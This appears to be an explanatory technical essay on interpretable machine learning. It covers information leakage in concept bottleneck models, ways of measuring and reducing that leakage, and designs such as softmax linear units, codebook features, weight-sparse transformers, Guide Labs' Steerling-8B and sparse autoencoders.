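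Another test suggests that the concepts constrain the decision. Koh and colleagues trained the models on images with each species pasted onto its own type of background, then shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary network misclassified 62.7% of the birds, while the joint model misclassified 48.2%. Many species share an attribute such as black wings, so each attribute appeared against many backgrounds during training, which made the encoder less likely to associate it with any one of them.

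One exception was a joint X-ray model with λ = 0.01, where replacing the predicted findings with the true ones slightly increased the error. Its decoder seems to have relied on information in the predicted scores that the true findings did not contain.

### A second bit in the decimals

For example, suppose a model has one concept, whether the patient has a bone spur, and predicts whether the patient will need surgery. Half the patients have a spur, half will need surgery, and the two are unrelated. The encoder can detect both from the image and produces one of four equally common scores.

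| Score | Bone spur, after rounding | Surgery |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | No | No |
| 0.15 | No | Yes |
| 0.85 | Yes | No |
| 0.95 | Yes | Yes |

The score carries two bits, one about the spur and one about surgery. Rounding it to 0 or 1 always gives the right answer about the spur, so concept accuracy is 100%. A decoder that receives the full score also predicts surgery with 100% accuracy. But if the network rounds the score before the decoder receives it, the bit about surgery is lost. Half the patients with each rounded score have surgery, so label accuracy falls to 50%, the same as guessing.

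Interventions on this model would be misleading. Under the percentile rule, "absent" becomes 0.05 and "present" becomes 0.95. A radiologist who changes a patient's score from "absent" to "present" sees the prediction change from no surgery to surgery, and would conclude that the model treats spurs as a reason to operate. If she sets every patient's score to the true value by this rule, accuracy falls from 100% to 50%.

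Joint training favors such a code. The usual concept loss is −ln of the probability that the score gives to the right answer, which averages 0.107 nats over the four scores. Perfect scores of 0 and 1 would reduce this to zero but raise the label loss from 0 to ln 2 ≈ 0.693 nats. The leak gives a lower total loss than perfect scores whenever λ is below 0.693/0.107 ≈ 6.5. For the birds, Koh and colleagues used λ = 0.01. A larger λ doesn't rule out the leak, because the encoder can move the scores closer to 0 and 1. With scores of 0.001, 0.01, 0.99 and 0.999, the leak still gives a lower total loss for any λ below about 125.

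### Scores that predict too much

Real models behave similarly. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) trained knee X-ray models, each with a code that held only one of the ten findings. As a reference, they trained a decoder on the radiologists' scores. The table shows the error in the grade, and its middle column gives the range over the ten findings.

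| What the decoder receives | One finding | All ten findings |
|---|---|---|
| True findings | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |
| Independent encoder's scores | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| Sequential encoder's scores | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Joint encoder's scores | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |

The joint model with only its least useful finding had a lower error than a decoder given the true value of the most useful one. It also did nearly as well with one finding as with all ten. The single score must therefore have carried much information about the grade beyond the finding it was named for. A model with all ten findings needs less of this extra information, so the experiment doesn't show how much such a model leaks.

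Margeloiu and colleagues suggest that independent training may be the only kind that works as intended. For nine of the ten findings, the sequential models' scores also predicted the grade slightly better than the true finding did, even though their encoders train without the grade labels.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, found a clear case of leakage in sequential training. They trained an encoder to detect fours and fives, using images of handwritten digits that included no fours or fives. Both true concept values were "no" for every image, so they carried no information. They then froze the encoder and trained a decoder to predict from the encoder's two scores whether each digit was odd or even. The decoder was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

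Training did not reward the encoder for helping the decoder, but the probability it assigns to "four" depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between "four" and "not four". An image that slightly resembles a four therefore gets a slightly higher probability than one that doesn't. The two probabilities roughly followed the direction in which the images vary most. Position along that direction alone predicts odd or even with 86% accuracy, so the decoder only had to learn to use it.

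When the code lacks a concept that the task requires, the scores for the other concepts can carry the missing information. In another test by Mahinpei and colleagues, the label depended on three independent numbers and was "yes" if at least two were positive. Someone who knows the signs of only two numbers can be sure of the label when the signs agree but has to guess when they differ, which gives 75% accuracy. The test measured performance by AUC, the probability that a random "yes" case gets a higher score than a random "no" case, with ties counting half. The true signs of two numbers gave an AUC of 0.875. A joint model with concepts for only those two reached 0.999, and each of its concept scores also predicted the sign of the third number, with an AUC of about 0.75.

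Adding an unlabelled slot to the code did not reliably solve the problem, because the slot often failed to pick up the missing concept and sometimes carried information about the labelled ones. Removing correlations between the concepts' representations did not reliably solve it either, because uncorrelated variables can still share information. For example, a number that is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1 is uncorrelated with its square, even though it determines the square.

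An encoder may also predict a concept correctly from the wrong part of the image. Margeloiu and colleagues mapped which pixels affected the score for wing pattern and found that they covered the whole bird. The score for leg colour did not depend mainly on the leg. The majority vote in the bird data may encourage this, because an encoder that recognises a crow can produce the attributes of crows without examining its wings. The model would then derive the attributes from the species, the reverse of what its explanation implies. Margeloiu and colleagues caution that their mapping methods may not suit these models.

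### Why random concepts work

Labelling concepts by hand is expensive, so many newer models take their concepts from a language model and score images against them with a network trained on pictures and captions. In several of these models, a large enough random set of concepts gave nearly the same accuracy as a carefully chosen set. *VLG-CBM* (Srivastava, Yan and Weng, 2024) explains this by counting dimensions.

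Suppose an image network produces a vector z of d numbers, and a concept layer turns it into k scores, each a weighted sum of those numbers:

s = Wz.

If the weights in W are random, the scores mean nothing. But if k is at least d, the decoder has at least as many equations as unknowns, and random equations are almost certain to be independent, so it can still recover z exactly. Any linear classifier that works on z therefore also works on the scores, after a change of weights.

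If k is smaller than d, the scores cover k random directions out of d. Let w be the weights of the classifier to be reproduced. On average, a fraction k/d of its squared length lies in the directions covered, so the expected squared error satisfies

E(k) ≤ v (1 − k/d) ‖w‖²,

where v is the largest variance of z in any direction. For a vector of 512 numbers, 128 random scores reduce this bound by a quarter, and 512 reduce it to zero.

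The proof assumes linear layers and scores with unlimited precision, but many real models do have linear layers. In such a model, someone could give the random scores names like "webbed feet" without changing the label accuracy. High label accuracy is therefore no evidence that a concept layer captures its concepts.

Srivastava and colleagues respond by limiting how many concepts each decision can use. They also trained the concept layer of their model, VLG-CBM, on labels from an object detector, which marks where in the image each attribute appears. With an average of five concepts per decision, it was 4.27 to 51.09 percentage points more accurate than earlier models. But the five scores are still continuous numbers, so they can still carry information beyond the concepts they represent, which is called leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*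 (2025) reports that VLG-CBM avoided leakage on one dataset but had 92% leakage on the same test with CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces.

### Two measures of leakage

In the surgery example we could see the leak because we knew the code. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, define two measures for models whose code nobody has worked out. Concepts-task leakage compares how much a learned score ĉᵢ tells about the label y with how much the true concept cᵢ tells:

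CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ;y) − I(cᵢ;y)] / H(y)).

In the surgery example, the score contains one bit of information about surgery and the true concept contains none. Surgery has an entropy of one bit, so the leakage is 1, the highest possible value.

Interconcept leakage compares how much two learned scores tell about each other with how much the true concepts do:

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ;ĉⱼ)/√(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ;cⱼ)/√(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ))).

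Bone spurs and a narrowed joint often occur together, so their scores should share some information. The measure counts only the information the scores share beyond that expected amount. Both measures must be estimated from samples.

Two models that Parisini and colleagues trained on images of simple three-dimensional shapes show why such measures are needed. Both predicted every concept and every label correctly. When the true concept values replaced the predicted ones, the first model still got every label right, but the second model's accuracy fell by 67 percentage points. The models differed only in the λ used in training, which was 0.1 for the first and 0.01 for the second.

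Across eight data settings, the accuracy lost under full intervention had correlations of 0.49 to 0.84 with concepts-task leakage and 0.41 to 0.86 with interconcept leakage. An older measure, which tests how well a small network can predict one concept from another's score, had correlations of −0.06 to 0.82. It also indicated substantial leakage in models with rounded concepts, where both newer measures were close to zero.

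Parisini and colleagues then used the measures to look for causes of leakage. A larger λ reduced leakage but never eliminated it, and when λ was above about 10, the models sometimes stopped learning the task properly. Logits leaked more than probabilities. Removing some concepts increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons. When the label was not a linear function of the concepts, a linear decoder increased leakage in 7 of 9 comparisons, since the encoder then had to compute part of the function that the decoder could not. This is a drawback of linear decoders, which designers often choose because people can read their weights.

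The measures can miss a leak that appears only when scores are combined. Suppose two scores each contain a hidden bit, and the patient needs surgery exactly when the bits differ. If the bits are independent fair coin flips, neither score alone helps predict surgery or the other score. Both measures are then zero, although the decoder can predict surgery perfectly from the two scores together. The measures also miss any side channel, because they are computed only from the concept scores.

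### Rounding the concepts

The most direct fix is to let only rounded concept scores through. Almudévar and colleagues attribute this design, the hard concept bottleneck model, to Havasi and colleagues (2022). *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested rounding on artificial data whose concepts carried no information about the label. The models were highly accurate with full scores, but rounding the scores reduced accuracy to about 50%, as it should when the concepts are uninformative.

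Rounding limits the decoder to one bit per concept, but 112 concepts still give it 112 bits, far more than the 7.6 needed to identify one of 200 species. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of random yes-or-no concepts can carry a lot of information about handwritten digits. The encoder's errors can also leak information. If it wrongly reports bone spurs in healthy knees mainly when the patient is older, its rounded answers carry some information about age. Rounding therefore works best when the encoder trains without the label and is nearly always right about the concepts.

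Rounding the concept predictions lowers accuracy whenever the concepts don't determine the label. Havasi and colleagues tried to recover some of that accuracy by predicting the concepts one after another, so that each prediction can depend on the earlier ones. The model can then represent correlations between concepts, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint, while the decoder still receives only rounded predictions.

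### Penalising what the concept does not explain

Almudévar and colleagues keep the real-valued scores but penalise I(Zⱼ;X|Cⱼ), the information that score Zⱼ carries about the input beyond its concept Cⱼ. To estimate it, their Minimal Concept Bottleneck Models predict the score from the concept. If p(zⱼ|x) is the encoder's distribution for an image and q(zⱼ|cⱼ) is the distribution predicted from the true concept, then

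E[KL(p(zⱼ|x) ‖ q(zⱼ|cⱼ))] = I(Zⱼ;X|Cⱼ) + E[KL(p(zⱼ|cⱼ) ‖ q(zⱼ|cⱼ))].

As in the variational information bottleneck, the left-hand side is an upper bound, here on the leak.

For yes-or-no concepts, q is a Gaussian with variance 1, centred at 3 when the concept is present and at −3 when it is absent. The encoder also adds noise with variance 1, so the penalty is half the squared distance between the encoder's mean and the centre of q. It pulls the scores of all patients with a spur towards 3, whether or not they need surgery.

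Suppose the encoder still signals surgery by moving the score 0.2 above or below the target. The noise now hides most of the difference, and by the channel formula the shift carries at most ½ log₂(1 + 0.2²) ≈ 0.03 bits. Even the best possible decoder would identify surgery correctly only 58% of the time. A shift of 1 would raise this to 84%, at a penalty of 0.5 nats. As with any noisy bottleneck, this protection disappears if the finished model runs without the noise.

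A penalty on all the information in a score would be less selective. Since the encoder computes the score from the image alone,

I(Zⱼ;X) = I(Zⱼ;Cⱼ) + I(Zⱼ;X|Cⱼ).

In the surgery example, each term on the right is one bit. Such a penalty would apply equally to the bit about the spur and the bit about surgery, and at λ = 1 the two are equally valuable in the training objective. Conditioning the penalty on the concept exempts the bit about the spur.

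Almudévar and colleagues tested their method on five image datasets, leaving out some of the facts that the label depends on or correlates with. They measured leakage as the share of uncertainty about these facts that the code removes, beyond what the true concepts remove. In the table, "rounded" is the version that predicts concepts one after another, and "minimal" is their method with its strongest penalty. All figures are percentages.

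| Dataset | Leakage, standard | Leakage, minimal | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, rounded | Accuracy, minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (simple objects) | 28.1 | 0.0 | 99.9 | 24.2 | 24.9 |
| Shapes3D (simple scenes) | 18.1 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 29.7 | 30.1 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 18.5 | 17.6 | 73.8 | 68.9 | 70.5 |
| Birds | 3.8 | 2.4 | 77.6 | 75.5 | 73.5 |
| AwA2 (animals) | 1.4 | 0.7 | 91.1 | 89.9 | 88.7 |

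On the two artificial datasets, the method removed all the measured leakage, and accuracy fell to about what the rounded concepts give. The standard models had been almost perfect at a task for which their concepts were nearly useless. On photographs, accuracy fell by only two to four points, but much of the leakage remained. Leakage hardly changed on CIFAR-10, which Almudévar and colleagues attribute to the variety of the images and the limits of the encoder.

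On Shapes3D, where the task was to name an object's shape, a weaker penalty reduced leakage of information about floor and wall colours from 18.1% to 2.5% while accuracy stayed at 100%. Information about the shape evidently still passed through the bottleneck, so a low leakage figure is reassuring only about the kinds of information it measures.

The penalty also made interventions more reliable. In the standard models, correcting many concepts sometimes increased the error. With a weak or medium penalty, corrections reduced the error more than in any other model tested, except on the animal data, where all the models did about equally well.

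### The case for leakage

All these repairs reduce accuracy when the concepts are incomplete. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that concepts are normally incomplete and that researchers are wrong to treat all leakage as a defect. Few datasets have labels for everything that matters to a task, and nobody can list every relevant concept in advance.

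The loss is easy to state exactly. The concepts are incomplete if

I(Y;X|C) > 0,

which means that the image tells something about the label that the true concepts don't. A model limited to the true concepts has a label loss of at least H(Y|C), while an unrestricted model could reach H(Y|X). If the image determines the concepts, the difference between the two is I(Y;X|C). No training method can remove this gap without letting more information through. In the surgery example the gap is one bit, which is everything there is to know about the label. In the test with three numbers it is half a bit, because two signs leave the label undecided half the time.

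Espinosa Zarlenga therefore asks which leaks are benign. The code has two parts, one that represents the concepts, which people can overwrite, and a residual R. A leak is benign if it meets two conditions. First, the residual must supply the information about the label Y that the input X contains but the concepts C lack, so that I(Y;R|C) ≈ I(Y;X|C). Second, each concept's information about the label must stay in that concept's part of the code, so that overwriting that part has the intended effect.

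A change to the training encourages such leaks. It adds the label loss that the model would have if somebody had corrected all its concepts. With a sufficiently flexible decoder, the lowest value this loss can reach is

H(Y|C,R) = H(Y|C) − I(Y;R|C).

The encoder cannot change H(Y|C), so minimising the loss maximises I(Y;R|C), which is the first condition. Espinosa Zarlenga has no proof for the second condition, but argues that training tends to find simple solutions, and that it is simpler for the decoder to use the corrected concepts than for the encoder to store the same information elsewhere.

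The main experiment used the bird data with only 22 of the 112 attributes. An independent model identified 47.6% of the birds, while a hybrid model with 500 unlabelled numbers alongside the 22 concepts identified 73.3%. The two models predicted the concepts almost equally well, with AUCs of 93.9% and 93.7%. Correcting the concepts had little effect on hybrids of this size without the extra loss. With the loss, corrections improved accuracy considerably, and the hybrid remained more accurate than the independent model.

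Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five largest weights for each species in the models' linear decoders. On average, the hybrid shared 4.31 of the five with the independent model. Two independent models trained from different random seeds shared 4.45, while a hybrid trained without the extra loss shared only 2.01 with the independent model. By this measure, the well-trained hybrid used the concepts much as a model with very little leakage did.

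These results show that interventions can work despite leakage, depending on where the leaked information is stored. In the surgery example, a correction overwrites the number that carries the hidden bit, so the bit is lost, whereas the hybrid stores the leaked information in separate numbers that corrections don't change. Espinosa Zarlenga applied the extra loss to models without this separation, using animal data with only 9 of 85 attributes. These models started with higher accuracy than independent models but lost some of it as corrections were applied.

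### What the defence leaves unexplained

The hybrid is a good choice for someone who wants to correct a model's mistakes, but there is less reason to prefer it for understanding why the model gave a particular answer. Its accuracy was 25.7 percentage points higher than the independent model's, so it was right where the independent model was wrong for at least a quarter of the birds, but much of that gain came from 500 numbers that nobody can interpret.

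The unlabelled numbers could still matter a lot despite the overlap between the largest weights. Suppose the five largest weights belong to concepts and all equal 1, while each of the 500 unlabelled numbers has a weight of 0.1. If all the inputs vary independently with a variance of 1, the five concepts add 5 × 1² = 5 to the variance of a species' score, and the unlabelled numbers add 500 × 0.1² = 5. Half the variance would then come from the unlabelled numbers, even though none of them would appear in a list of the most important inputs.

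In some leaky designs, interventions can also succeed for another reason. In concept embedding models, the encoder computes two vectors for each concept from the image, one for "present" and one for "absent", and the score determines how to mix them. An intervention selects one of the two. During training, some interventions select the vector that matches the true concept, so the encoder can learn to put more information about the label in that vector. Parisini and colleagues found this effect on the bird data and one artificial dataset, but not on three others. Where it occurs, a correction may improve the prediction partly because it selects a more informative vector, rather than because the decoder uses the concept. The hybrid avoids this problem because a correction there only writes in a 0 or 1.

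Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that a leaky model's concepts only partly explain its predictions, but argues that the same is true of a leak-free model when the concepts are incomplete. This conflates explaining why a bird belongs to a species with explaining why the model predicted that species. Twenty-two attributes may not be enough to explain why a bird is a crow and not a raven. But if a decoder receives only 22 rounded attribute predictions, a person can read everything it used to produce its output, even when the output is wrong. The hybrid classifies birds more accurately, but its concepts explain its predictions less completely.

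The difference matters most when a model uses something it shouldn't. A hybrid X-ray model could respond correctly whenever a radiologist changes a finding, and still raise the grade for every image with the mark of one hospital's scanner. On patients from the same hospitals, its accuracy and its response to interventions could both be excellent. Espinosa Zarlenga considers such shortcuts a legitimate concern, but one that applies to neural networks in general. That is true, but many people would choose a concept bottleneck because they hoped it would let them see such a shortcut. With a rounded bottleneck, the mark could still affect how the encoder reads a finding, but it could change the grade only by changing one of the ten answers, which a radiologist can compare with the image.

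Parisini and colleagues recommend training several decoders on the true concepts, starting with a linear one, before training a concept model. If even a very flexible decoder is not accurate enough, and no more labelled concepts are available, they conclude that the task does not suit this approach. Few tasks involving open-ended text would pass this check, so designers of language models with concept layers usually have to decide how to handle the information their concepts leave out.

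## Can a language model be built around a readable layer?

An ordinary language model has no narrow point like the ten scores in the knee X-ray model. Designers who want to make one of its layers readable have to deal with information that bypasses that layer, as well as information that their concepts leave out.

### The residual stream

Most language models are transformers, which keep a vector h for each token in the text and update it in every layer:

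h ← h + attention(h, vectors at earlier positions),

h ← h + MLP(h).

The attention step has several heads, each of which copies information from earlier positions. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small network that processes each position separately. Both steps add their output to h instead of replacing it. This running sum is called the residual stream, and the path that carries h forward unchanged is called a skip connection. Skip connections make deep networks easier to train, but they carry information past every attention step and MLP.

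If an engineer forces the MLP in layer 10 of a 32-layer model to output only a short list of readable items, whatever was in h before that MLP is still there afterwards, and the other 63 attention steps and MLPs remain unrestricted. If she replaces the whole vector h with readable items at only one position, the attention heads in layer 11 can copy the missing information from earlier positions. To make all the information pass through the readable items, she has to replace the whole vector at every position at the same depth. The data processing inequality then applies as it does to the X-ray model.

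### Softmax linear units

In 2022, researchers at Anthropic tried to make the MLPs themselves easier to read. An MLP computes thousands of numbers, called neurons. It then applies an activation function to them and adds a weighted sum of the results to the stream. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things. One explanation, called superposition, is that the network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a pattern across several neurons.

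Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the usual activation function with

SoLU(x)ᵢ = xᵢ · exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ).

This function preserves a large value on a single neuron and shrinks values that are spread over many. With four neurons, an input of (4, 0, 0, 0) gives about (3.8, 0, 0, 0). An input of the same length split over two neurons, (2.83, 2.83, 0, 0), gives about (1.34, 1.34, 0, 0), which is half as long as the first output. This pushes training toward giving each important feature its own neuron.

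To test the result, evaluators looked at texts that strongly activated each neuron, without knowing which model the neuron came from. The share of neurons for which they could quickly find a meaning rose from about 35% to about 60%.

The new function made the models worse at predicting text, so Elhage and colleagues added a layer normalisation after it, which restored performance. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean from the values and divides them by their standard deviation. Apart from learned scale factors, this gives every vector the same length, and in the example both outputs have length 2. A feature spread over several neurons can therefore still pass through at full strength when no single neuron is strongly active.

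Elhage and colleagues found signs that the models were using this loophole. Some features had become easier to read, but others seemed to have moved into small, spread-out activations that were even harder to interpret than before. The researchers still considered the change worthwhile because people could understand more of the neurons. But the share of readable neurons can rise whether the remaining features disappear or move somewhere less visible, so it doesn't measure how much of the computation people understand.

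### Codebooks

*Codebook Features* (2023) describes transformers that replace a layer's activations with a combination of a few vectors from a fixed list, called a codebook. Since the list is finite, researchers can look up which texts trigger each entry. The codebooks come after either the attention heads or the MLPs, just before the output joins the residual stream. The stream is not passed through a codebook, because deep networks are hard to train without an intact one. The restricted networks performed only modestly worse than ordinary ones.

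The placement of the codebooks determines what they constrain. Information can move between positions only through attention heads. If every head in every layer has a codebook, everything that reaches a position from earlier text arrives as codebook entries. The residual stream at that position then depends only on those entries, the current token and its place in the text. If only the MLPs have codebooks, the heads can still carry unrestricted information between positions.

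Even with a codebook on every head, there may be a lot to read. If each codebook has 1,024 entries and each head uses eight of them, the choice can carry up to about 65 bits per head. A model with 12 layers of 12 heads could pass about 9,300 bits to each position, more than a 500-token text can carry. A person who knew all the entries would still have to work out how the MLPs combine them.

### Transformers with few connections

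Gao and colleagues at OpenAI restricted the connections instead of the activations in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They trained small transformers in which nearly all the weights are zero, so each neuron interacts with only a few dimensions of the residual stream. They then looked for the smallest part of the network that could do a simple task, such as closing a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it.

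Researchers checked each part by fixing everything else in the network at its average value. If the network still does the task, the information it needs must pass through the part they kept. These parts were about 16 times smaller than the corresponding parts of ordinary models with a similar loss, and some were small enough to trace each step by hand.

The method has no narrow layer and no prepared list of names, so people have to work out what each component represents. The sparse models also needed roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability. Larger models gave a better trade-off between ability and readability, but Gao and colleagues had not managed to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

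### Named concepts in a language model

A text classifier is much easier to build around a readable layer, because the layer can sit between the language model and the label. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) uses a layer in which each neuron learns one named concept. An earlier design relied on GPT-4 to label the concepts in every text. The newer method does not need a language model for this and works on datasets of more than 500,000 texts. Its accuracy was close to that of ordinary classifiers. The label depends on the text only through the concept scores, though the scores can still leak information beyond the named concepts, as they do in image models.

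Generating text requires much more information than classifying it. Identifying one of four news topics takes 2 bits, while one token from the vocabulary of Llama-3.1-8B can carry up to 17 bits, so a short list of topics or sentiments cannot determine the next word. The text-generating version of the model therefore also has unlabelled neurons, which must supply the information about wording that the named concepts lack. Training discourages these neurons from duplicating the concepts.

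Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes a similar design with many more concepts. The startup trained an 8-billion-parameter model, Steerling-8B, on 1.35 trillion tokens of text that an automated system had labelled with 33,732 concepts, such as "Risk and Danger" and "Second-Person Address". Steerling-8B fills in masked tokens in blocks of 64 instead of writing strictly from left to right, but Guide Labs also tested the design in smaller models that write from left to right, as most language models do.

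The concept module comes after the last layer and splits the vector at each position into three parts:

h̄ = k̂ + û + ε.

Here k̂ is a weighted sum of vectors for the named concepts, and û is the same for 101,196 concepts that the model discovers during training. The residual, ε = h − k̂ − û, is whatever remains. An output layer then multiplies h̄ by a set of weights W_y for each possible token y, which gives the token's score, or logit:

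ℓ_y = k̂·W_y + û·W_y + ε·W_y.

The formula shows exactly how much each concept adds to each logit. No later attention step or skip connection can carry information past the module, because only the output layer follows it. But substituting the definition of ε into the first equation gives h̄ = h, so when the finished model runs normally, its output is the same as it would be without the module. The module divides the logits into labelled portions but does not limit what can affect them.

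Training encourages the model to put useful information in the concepts. It rewards the model when its named concepts match the labels, and trains û to represent what those concepts leave out. It also randomly removes parts of ε, so the model learns not to depend on them.

*Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) described the module without a residual. The output layer then receives only k̂ + û, so the concepts limit what can reach it. Guide Labs later compared the two versions in a model with about 1.5 billion parameters. On HellaSwag, where a model picks the most plausible continuation and guessing scores 25%, accuracy levelled off at about 36% with the residual and 31% without it. The final model kept the residual.

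### How much comes through the named concepts

Guide Labs measures the contribution of the concepts to a token's logit as

(|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y|) / (|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y| + |ε·W_y|).

The finished model averaged 0.876 on held-out text. An earlier announcement, Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), reports over 84%. Both figures are the developer's own measurements, and both combine named and discovered concepts, so they do not show how much comes through concepts named before training.

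An outside test suggests that named concepts may account for only a small share. In *Can You See What's Inside?*, Morishige (2026) ran the released model on the sentence "Python is a popular programming language". Named concepts made up 7% to 18% of the representation at each token, and discovered concepts made up most of the rest. This is weak evidence because it comes from an engineer's blog post that tested one sentence. The percentages also measure the model's internal state, so they are not directly comparable with Guide Labs' share of the logits.

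After the final stage of training, the module uses at most 32 named and 128 discovered concepts per token. The choice of named concepts can carry up to about 360 bits, and the choice of discovered concepts up to about 1,400. The strength of each concept can carry additional information.

People label the discovered concepts after training by looking at which tokens each one promotes. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) gives examples such as British spelling, misspelled words, and "you" in six languages. On Guide Labs' measure of coherence, most named concepts scored between 0.35 and 0.45 and most discovered ones between 0.20 and 0.30, though the two groups overlapped considerably. A list of promoted tokens shows how a concept affects the output, but not what in the input activates it.

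The 0.876 figure also measures the size of the contributions, not their effect on the choice of token. Only differences between logits affect that choice. Suppose the concepts add 8 to the logits of both "yes" and "no", while the residual adds 1 to "yes" and nothing to "no". By the formula, concepts contribute 89% of the logit for "yes", even though only the residual makes "yes" more likely than "no".

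Removing the residual ε from the finished model is a more direct test. Guide Labs reports that this had only a small effect on several benchmarks, so the model did not rely heavily on ε for those tasks. But the discovered concepts were still in place, so the result does not show that the named concepts alone are enough.

### Do the names fit?

The scores of the named concepts can also leak information about other things. For example, Guide Labs says a "sports" concept might contain hidden information about gender. To discourage this, Guide Labs often replaced the model's own concept scores with the true labels during training, before they reached the output layer. It took this idea from Koh and colleagues' independent training.

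In tests on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, a language model rated from 1 to 5 how well the tokens that each concept promotes match its name. The average rating reached about 3.7 when training kept using the true labels half the time, but stayed near 2.6 when training gradually stopped using them. Performance on language tasks was unaffected, so good predictions evidently did not require the concepts to keep their intended meanings.

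For Steerling-8B, Guide Labs phased out the true labels only in a final stage of training, and the rating stayed at 3.77. True labels may mainly be needed to keep concepts matched to their names while the model is still learning them. But the rating would not detect whether a "sports" concept that promoted the right words also carried information about gender.

Training also penalises correlation between k̂ and û, so that the discovered concepts do not repeat what the named ones contain. This measure of overlap stayed low for most of the main training run but rose sharply in the last third. Further training reduced it from 1.91 to 1.55. Even a value of zero would rule out only linear relationships, so k̂ and û could still share information.

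Intervening on the model is another way to test the names. Guide Labs steered the model towards randomly chosen concepts, and a language model rated the results from 0 to 2 for how clearly the concept appeared and how well the text read.

| Method | Concept present | Text quality |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.03 | 1.11 |
| Concept described in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 |
| Steering after the main training run | 1.07 | 0.97 |
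| Steering after further training | 1.25 | 1.06 |

Steering clearly changed the output. However, Guide Labs steered by adding the concept's vector to the residual stream in earlier layers, which differs from a radiologist correcting a single score in the bottleneck. After the main training run, about a third of the concepts did not activate at any steering strength. Further training then directly rewarded the model for activating the steered concept and producing words associated with it. The improved scores show that the model learned to respond to these vectors, but they are weaker evidence that the same concepts determine what it writes without steering.

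A forum post about the model, also titled *Steerling-8B*, raises the related concern that training activations to match labels could make a model look interpretable even if the labelled concepts do not cause its decisions. In Steerling-8B each active concept does contribute to the logits, but the main computation happens earlier, in 32 layers that process the text without any readable restriction before h reaches the module. If the model gives bad financial advice, an active concept such as "Investing and Capital Markets" may show only that the sentence is about investing. Guide Labs accepts that its guarantee covers specific questions about the output, not every neuron or attention head.

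### Does the cost shrink with scale?

In Guide Labs' comparison on seven benchmarks, Steerling-8B averaged 51.6%, ahead of LLaMA2 7B at 48.2% and DeepSeek 7B at 49.3%, but behind LLaMA3 8B at 60.0% and OLMo 2 7B at 67.3%. The other models used at least twice as much computing power and differed in training data and architecture, so the comparison cannot isolate any loss in performance caused by the concept module.

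To measure how much the module reduces performance, Guide Labs trained smaller models with and without it. The largest concept models in this comparison used about 1/250 as much computing power as Steerling-8B. Guide Labs concludes that the module causes a small loss of performance that stays constant with scale.

The evidence for a fixed loss is weaker than this suggests. In the fitted curves, the prediction loss is proportional to C^α, where C is the amount of computation. For ordinary language models, α was −0.060 without the module and −0.070 with it. For diffusion models like Steerling-8B, α was −0.053 without it and −0.072 with it. Taken literally, these exponents mean that every tenfold increase in computation would reduce the loss of models with the module by an extra 2% to 4%, and they would eventually overtake models without it.

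The concept list is the same size in every model. Guide Labs suggests that this puts the smallest models at a particular disadvantage and makes the improvement with scale look steeper. The module accounts for about 89% of the parameters in a 10-million-parameter model but only 4% in Steerling-8B. There is no sign that the penalty grows at these small scales, but the results do not establish what happens in much larger models.

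The module's share of the parameters also shrinks only if the list of named concepts stays the same length. Each named concept uses two sets of 4,096 weights, one to detect it and one to represent it. A million named concepts would therefore need about 8.2 billion parameters, roughly as many as all of Steerling-8B. Guide Labs hopes to reach millions of concepts, which would require a more compact design or a much larger model.

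All the concept models in the scaling comparison also kept the residual. Their small loss of performance came from training a model to organise its information into concepts while still letting everything else through. Removing the residual caused a much larger loss in the 1.5-billion-parameter model, and Guide Labs kept the residual partly because nobody knew how that loss would change with scale. The experiments therefore suggest that large models may lose little performance when a readable account of the output is added, but they don't show how much performance large models would lose if all the information had to pass through readable concepts.

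This difference explains much of the variation in how much performance the designs lose. Restricting one route has little effect on performance when the network can send the same information another way, as it could with softmax linear units once layer normalisation restored the strength of spread-out features. Closing every route requires either cutting the whole residual stream at one depth, with no remainder term, or limiting connections throughout the network. Information that people cannot read must then pass through the readable part, where it may leak into the scores, or be lost.

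## Can a model's activations be passed through readable text?

Guide Labs kept an unreadable residual in its model because removing it hurt performance. An activation reader avoids this tradeoff because its bottleneck is in a separate system. The bottleneck limits only what the reader can report, so the model under study can still use any information the bottleneck leaves out.

### Sparse autoencoders

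A sparse autoencoder writes an activation h as

h = Σ sᵢdᵢ + e,

where each dᵢ is a vector from a learned dictionary, sᵢ is its strength, and e is the reconstruction error. In the top-k version, only the k largest strengths are kept and the rest are set to zero. Training minimises ‖e‖² and uses no labels.

Researchers label a dictionary vector afterwards by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly and naming what those texts have in common. Since a dictionary can have millions of entries, *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* uses language models to write and score the labels. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) instead trains a language model to write a label from the dictionary vector alone. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* warns that a label that performs well on one dataset may fail on another.

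Even perfect labels would not cover the error e. Training makes this error small on average, but a small component can still affect the prediction. In the surgery example, a shift of 0.1 in the bone-spur score was enough to determine it. One variant of the method addresses this by replacing h with its reconstruction in the model and training the autoencoder to preserve the model's predictions. This measures the lost information by its effect on the output.

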